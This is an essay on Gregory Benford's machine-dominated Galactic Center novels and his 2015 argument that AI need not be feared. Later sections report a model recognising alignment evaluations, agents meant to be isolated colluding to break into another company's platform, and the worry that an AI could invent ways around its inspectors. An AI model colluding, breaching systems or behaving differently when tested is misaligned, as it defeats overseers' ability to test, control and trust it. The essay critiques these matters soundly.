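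In the novels, an ecosystem of machines lives around the disk at the galactic centre. Photovores, huge thin sheets that hover on the pressure of light, feed on radiation from the disk and emit microwaves. Each species is tuned to its own part of the spectrum. The metallovore glides down on mirrored wings and eats them for their metal. It catches those that have drifted into poor orbits or whose surfaces have tarnished, which removes the least efficient. Smaller machines live on the metallovore's skin like barnacles and clean it. Closer to the disk, where no metal or ceramic lasts long, some of the mechs' descendants have given up solid bodies and exist as patterns of current in plasma.

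Benford had read that evolution goes fastest where the contrast in energy is greatest, as around volcanic vents on the ocean floor, and the edge of a black hole is an extreme case. The grazing photovores are at least partly livestock, because more intelligent machines control the herds' movements and live on the energy the herds collect. These machines stay further out, where it is safer.

### Must the machines be hostile?

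The war in the novels rests on reasoning that comes down to four steps:

1. Machines can survive in places that kill organisms.
2. Machines that reproduce undergo natural selection.
3. A mind that can copy itself need not value any one copy.
4. Machine civilizations therefore see organic life as a danger.

Benford argues for the first three in his essay, but not for the fourth.

Machines are better suited than animals to surviving near the galactic centre. Benford cites an estimate that an unshielded person within a hundred light years of the core would probably last only hours. He knew this when he set *Great Sky River* within ten light years of it, but chose the location for dramatic effect. Machines have limits too, as his plasma creatures show, but they can be built for conditions that no animal could stand.

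Benford says that self-reproducing machines would "inevitably" come under natural selection, which is a little too strong. Selection needs differences between copies, and the copies of VIRUS, the program in his 1970 story, were identical. Real copying sometimes introduces errors, so differences would eventually appear, but intelligent machines could check each copy against the original and scrap the faulty ones. Selection would take over only if they failed at this or didn't try.

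The idea about copies came out of long conversations with his friend Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky thought that people worry about death and individuality because evolution made them that way, and that minds which had never been through natural selection would have no need to. But the machines in the novels have been through natural selection, which would tend to produce machines that protect themselves, or at least their line of copies. Benford does describe them this way. The photovores panic when the metallovore comes, and the higher machines keep away from the disk because "the wise and valuable run no risks". Minsky's point still holds in a weaker form, because a machine with a recent backup has less to lose than a person.

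None of this leads to hostility. If anything, it makes hostility less likely, since machines that thrive beside a black hole have little use for a wet planet, and a mind with spare copies has less to fear from an armed human. Selection does, however, explain harm without hostility. The metallovore is not hostile to photovores and does not even notice their distress. Mechs might likewise wreck Snowglade for its metals, but they would have no reason to hunt down the survivors.

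The argument so far is not enough to account for a war. Organic societies may be dangerous because of what they can build. Presumably organic beings made the first machines, and any survivors could make more, which would compete with the existing machines for light and metal. This would give the mechs a motive to wipe out even a primitive people. It is a better argument than any in the essay, though it still assumes that the mechs could not simply watch such people or trade with them.

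The mechs have more specific motives in the stories. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Universal Schelling points*, Anders Sandberg (1997) describes humans at the galactic centre as scavengers hiding from the mechs, so the mechs can regard them as vermin. Humans also fight back in "A Hunger for the Infinite", where pilots reach the centre to destroy anything that matters to the mechs. In the last novel, human survival depends on three generations of one family, which makes them a target. These motives explain why the war continues, but they do not show that war between machines and organisms was inevitable.

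Any such war also requires the machines to spread until they meet somebody. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) doubted that they would. In his view, the urge to fill every available niche comes from natural selection, and a civilization that is no longer biological may change by some other mechanism. It would put using its resources efficiently ahead of getting more. Beyond a certain size, expansion would even be a handicap, because signals would take too long to cross the civilization.

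The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Biting Evolution Bullets*, that there can be "genes without DNA". Whatever copies itself with variations will come under selection, and the variants that spread will end up owning most of the territory, whatever the rest prefer. He also complained that Ćirković only pointed out that some other mechanism was possible and never calculated that it would win. Hanson conceded that a strong central government might prevent all this if it kept every colonist to the same standard personality. But it would have to act early, because once enough different colonists were on their way, nobody could call them back. (He was modest about his own forecast of the distant future, giving it at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants.)

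Hanson's argument is stronger, because a few expansionist civilizations are enough to fill a galaxy, while Ćirković's argument requires every civilization to hold back. Benford's mechs partly fit both accounts. They have spread across the galaxy, as Hanson would expect, but their richest society crowds around a single source of energy, which is closer to Ćirković's view. Even if Hanson is right and machines fill the galaxy, it doesn't follow that they would hate us.

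Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, avoid having to explain why machines would turn against organisms. His berserkers are robot warships left over from an ancient war between two alien species, and they destroy all life because their builders programmed them to. Benford's mechs have no such instructions, which makes them more interesting but leaves more to explain. His approach also raises a difficulty for Saberhagen's. If the berserkers' instructions could vary from copy to copy, those that put less effort into killing harmless creatures could put more into copying themselves, and the original order might not last.

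### Critics

Reviewers have mostly admired the scale of the series. The *Kirkus Reviews* review of *Sailing Bright Eternity* called it "stirring", and in 2000 Paul Witcover of *Sci Fi Weekly* ranked the series among the most ambitious sagas in science fiction. West, who had not read the novels in years, was struck again by a story that covers more than 36,000 years, and had never seen an invented ecology described so thoroughly.

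The series' length and age count against it. Christian Sauvé began his review of all six books, *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford* (2000), by asking whether they could be worth the time and money, and noted how much science fiction had changed while Benford was writing them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises the intellectual games in Benford's work but finds his characterisation sometimes weak.

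George Slusser's book-length study *Gregory Benford* (2014) appeared in a series on modern masters of science fiction. Its publisher, the University of Illinois Press, places Benford "at the heart of hard science fiction". Winter (2014), in *All Hail the Slide Rule?*, reviewed it for *Science Fiction Studies* together with books on Robert Heinlein and on British hard science fiction. Astronomers learned so much about the galactic centre during the 24 years Benford spent on the series that parts of the first two books were out of date before he had finished the last. Benford pointed this out himself, and it is a weakness by the standards of hard science fiction.

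## Benford's argument that AI need not be feared

Benford finished his last novel about the mechs in the summer of 1994. Twenty years later he wrote about the AI that people were actually building, in an essay for the website Edge.org, whose 2015 question asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people sent in essays that January, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Edge's prompt mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence and Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race.

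Frankenstein is an enduring icon but a misleading one, Benford (2015) replied in *Fear Not The AI*. His short essay makes five main claims:

1. People's fear of dangerous programs will make them inspect and test AI closely enough to stop runaway uses.
2. Harmful code may evolve unseen, but defensive code evolves faster because people direct it.
3. An AI that tried to take over would have to beat humans in the physical world, where they are very hard to kill.
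4. The only real worry is that people will lose confidence in themselves if machines outdo them at the highest levels.
5. Machines have shown no originality so far, and perhaps never will.

### Inspection and trials

Benford's example is the self-driving car. He puts the chance that its algorithm will "suddenly, deliberately kill the passenger" at zero, provided the designers are smart. This is easy to accept because it covers only deliberate killing, and a car that misreads the road can kill its passenger without intending to. Bostrom was mainly concerned with a third possibility, that a very capable system might pursue a goal its makers had specified badly. Benford touches on this when he mentions the "unforeseen implications of algorithms", but he offers the same remedy. He says any AI that can act in the physical world will get a lot of inspection, then field trials, then a period of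 limited use.

Engineers made aircraft safe in much this way, and AI developers now do a good deal of testing too. But testing works less well on a product that can recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. But a trial predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way in both, and testers can no longer assume that it does.

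Outside sceptics do investigate AI, as Benford expected, but sometimes only after the damage is done. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that many OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test had communicated and joined in breaking into another company's platform. Benford had promised close inspection for AI with abilities in the physical world, "where we actually live", but software that can do harm entirely over a network needs it just as much.

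### Code that evolves unseen

Benford himself raises the weakest point in the inspection argument. Sabotage programs like Stuxnet are already circulating, he writes, and programmers already have tools for breeding software by random variation and selection. Such programs could "mutate and evolve by chance", especially where nobody is looking. If they spread their work over many computers, someone who found one piece might have no idea what the whole was doing. He concedes that some "might well escape such steely glare" from the sceptical inspectors.

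This is a bigger concession than Benford makes it out to be. Suppose inspectors have a 99% chance of catching each harmful program, independent of the others. If 500 such programs come along, the chance of catching all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. One escape need not be a disaster, but a few paragraphs earlier he had said that no adventurous algorithm would escape.

His answer is that defences can evolve "in Lamarckian fashion". Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who wrote before Darwin, thought that animals pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Programmers can do this with software, because they copy each repair into the next version instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The advantage is real. If a program works only when ten on-off switches are all set correctly, blind guessing has 1,024 combinations to get through, while somebody who can see which switches are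 wrong needs ten changes at most. (Natural selection does better than blind guessing when a partly correct setting already brings some benefit.)

However, Benford expects most sabotage code to come from "bad actors", who can repair and improve it as deliberately as any defender. His argument shows that designed code should beat code that evolves by accident, but not that defence beats attack. Fred Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error, which further limits what defenders can hope for.

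### Humans as opponents

Benford then appeals to human nature. People are "ugly, ornery and mean", and over hundreds of thousands of years they have outlasted predators, climate shocks and rival hominids. He sees traces of this past in sport, arguing that people enjoy chasing small, jumpy balls because their ancestors hunted small, jumpy animals, and he compares soccer to running down a rabbit. An AI that tried to take over the world would have to fight agile, angry humans on their own ground, and he expects the humans to win.

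But a machine could attack in ways that hunting instincts do little to counter, such as causing a blackout. Stuxnet did its damage through a plant's own controllers, and Benford had expected similar attacks on power grids. His evolutionary argument is also hard to reconcile with his argument about defensive code. If directed change is so much faster than natural selection, then humans, whose instincts took hundreds of thousands of years to form, are at a disadvantage against software that engineers can revise in weeks.

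A better argument for Benford's side, which he doesn't make, is that computers depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips. A machine that got rid of people would soon be in difficulty unless it could run all of that industry itself. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 tests the bet directly.

### Originality

Benford noted in 2015 that programmers still had trouble making an AI that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. They no longer have that trouble. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. When it didn't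 have those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time, so the result depended heavily on the instructions.

Passing for human is a test of imitation, and Benford cared more about originality. He called it "the really hard part of being smart" and thought it came from the unconscious, writing that we don't have ideas, they have us. He had used almost the same words in a 2012 interview with *Locus*, where he recalled the physicist Paul Dirac telling him how he found the Dirac equation. Dirac said it came to him while he was out walking near Cambridge and not thinking about the problem. He went to a pub, wrote it on the back of a menu and took the menu with him in case he forgot. Benford works in a similar way. He thinks over his problems for five minutes before going to sleep, then lies with his eyes shut in the morning, and about a third of the time he finds a useful idea.

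He therefore wondered whether an AI would need an unconscious too, and whether clever programming and random evolution could ever produce one. (A neural network arguably already has something like one, since much of what happens inside it is obscure even to its makers.) But Benford himself said that nobody understands originality in humans either, so the fairest test of a machine is what it produces.

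On that test the essay is out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach for much of the way, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so mathematicians can rely on it without knowing where the ideas came from. Alpöge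 deserves some of the credit for originality, and it is hard to say how much, but Benford's verdict that originality in AI was "utterly undemonstrated" no longer fits.

The evidence from physics, his own subject, is narrower. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Several of these had looked wrong at first, but the mistakes the model had found turned out to be in the human solutions. The problems were well defined, however. Benford had suggested a much harder one, the conflict between general relativity and quantum mechanics, where part of the difficulty is knowing what to calculate.

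Part of his position still holds. He ends the essay by saying that he would not fear an original AI, because he has "some good questions to ask it", and so far people have indeed been asking the questions. But that may not make such an AI safe. If it can invent a proof, it might also invent a way around its inspectors, so his argument from inspection gets weaker if AI becomes original.

### Lost confidence

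Benford's claim about self-confidence has aged best. He thought people could not deal well with AI that outperformed them at the very highest levels, though in 2015 he saw this as a small, distant threat that might never arrive. He was relaxed about ordinary job losses. Software had already replaced secretaries, middle managers and people who planned routes for truck companies, and he thought they seldom felt crushed and mostly moved on to something else. He gives no figures for this, and he admits that many young Europeans were out of work.

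*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Even before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, about 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. This supports Benford only indirectly, because mathematicians may expect to leave the field without thinking any less of their own ability. It does suggest that he was wrong about who would be affected. He thought the danger was small for most people and "especially for those reading this", but Edge's readers probably have more in common with research mathematicians than with truck dispatchers.

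Benford said that the picture would be clearer "a decade or two ahead", and that people could think about machines of this kind then. The first of those decades ended in 2025, so his timing was good. His advice to wait until then was more questionable. Waiting would be sensible if people could do the thinking quickly once the machines arrived, but if safeguards take years to develop, they needed to start before the picture was clear.

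### Robots and obedience

Benford had been less confident in *Real Robots* (2002), one of his columns for *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*. The column draws on *Beyond Human*, a television programme and book that he wrote with the biologist Elisabeth Malartre. The book came out in 2007, but the column already refers readers back to "Part I, Chapter 3". Benford begins with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the 1940s, under which a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either.

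Benford calls Asimov's laws of robotics "moral principles disguised as instructions". They gave Asimov a fine series of stories, each of which tested their limits, but an engineer needs something far more specific. People can choose whether to obey the law, but we would want robots, which may be stronger and tougher than we are, to obey it always. Benford says nobody knows how to force a machine to comply while leaving it some autonomy. Perhaps nobody ever will, because independence of mind may conflict with obedience. In that case, "we may have to accept some danger" in order to have useful robots.

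He also thought that people would end up giving robots emotions. Patients with damage to the emotional centres of the brain do things that seem rational to them but absurd or even suicidal to everyone else. A clever robot with no emotions might be just as hard to understand, and so hard to control. But if we gave a robot emotions, we could never be sure they were real. He pointed out that we only infer feelings from behaviour even with other people, and that juries are notoriously bad at telling when a witness is lying. Testers now have a similar difficulty when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, because good behaviour alone does not reveal the reason for it.

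Some of the column is more fanciful. Animals with complex brains need sleep, possibly to repair damage caused by consciousness, so Benford concludes that conscious robots will also need sleep and holidays.

*Beyond Human* seems to have ended on a calmer note. According to Publishers Weekly's review, it closes by arguing that the mind emerges from the complexity of the whole brain and can't be reduced to the workings of its parts, so robots and cyborgs (people with machine components) will probably never be more than sophisticated tools. The reviewer found this convincing, but it doesn't follow, because a sufficiently complex machine might have a mind for the same reason. In *The Coming of the Cyborgs*, Benford and Malartre (2002) had themselves explained emergence as complex behaviour arising from simple rules, which if anything makes machine minds more plausible. Even if robots and cyborgs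 did remain tools, they could still be dangerous.

In *Beyond Human*, Benford and Malartre also treat robots and the alteration of human bodies as two ends of the same development. This may explain some of their calm about AI, since people who are adding machine parts to themselves have less reason to see machines as a rival species.

The 2002 column and the 2015 Edge essay are compatible, since people would rely on inspection if they could not guarantee obedience. But the column is more careful and has held up better. In it, Benford treats some danger as a likely consequence of autonomy, whereas in the essay he expects inspectors to remove nearly all the danger.

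### What the mechs were for

Benford offered this reassurance after writing six novels in which machines dominate organic life. In the Edge essay, he dismisses AI takeover as "the theme of many bad sf movies". In the 2002 column on cyborgs, Benford and Malartre complain that stories of robot revolution have simple plots and seldom explore the subject in depth. This raises the question of whether he meant the mechs in his novels as a forecast, a warning or simply a good premise.

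Benford did not present the six novels as a warning. In *THE Forward Thinker*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times profile published just after he had delivered the last of them, he objects that the standard plot of American films and novels is "secret government technology goes bad". He says science fiction writers need not solve problems, but in sketching a future they want "to at least imply solutions", unless they are only going to write about everything breaking down. He was still an optimist in 2019, when he told Jean Marie Ward in *Gregory Benford Interview* that too much modern thinking was a kind of nihilism and that he did not want it in his work.

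There is an element of forecast. Ward also heard from him why machines dominate the galaxy in the novels: "they last longer", while people wear out. This is a serious conjecture about very long periods of time, and it says nothing about the next few decades on Earth. (The interview does not touch on any real AI system, and it is unclear what he makes of those released since.)

Benford's own account of the series mostly supports the third answer. In the 1995 essay on the galactic centre, he calls the superiority of machines in much of the galaxy "my main theme", and the region around the black hole "a good stage" for it. Humans would be part of the story but "certainly not the major players". He adds that science fiction examines the world by pushing it to extremes and asking about things that nobody can yet check. The mechs, then, are a dramatic premise built on an idea that he took seriously.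 Readers may still take a warning from them. Benford and Malartre say that fiction can be a valuable guide to new technology, and give the example of Leo Szilard, who read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and later helped both to create such weapons and to control them.

The novels and the Edge essay conflict less than they seem to, because their machines exist under different conditions. In the essay, people design and test most of the programs. The mechs reproduce by themselves, and natural selection has had ages to give them the survival instinct that, as Benford noted in 2002, engineers would otherwise have to put in. He leaves one route from the first situation to the second, through sabotage code that evolves while nobody is watching. If the defenders fell far enough behind that code, the result might resemble Snowglade, the Bishops' planet. The humans there are the kind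 he bets on in the essay, agile, angry and on their own territory, but only a few survive, and they live as fugitives.
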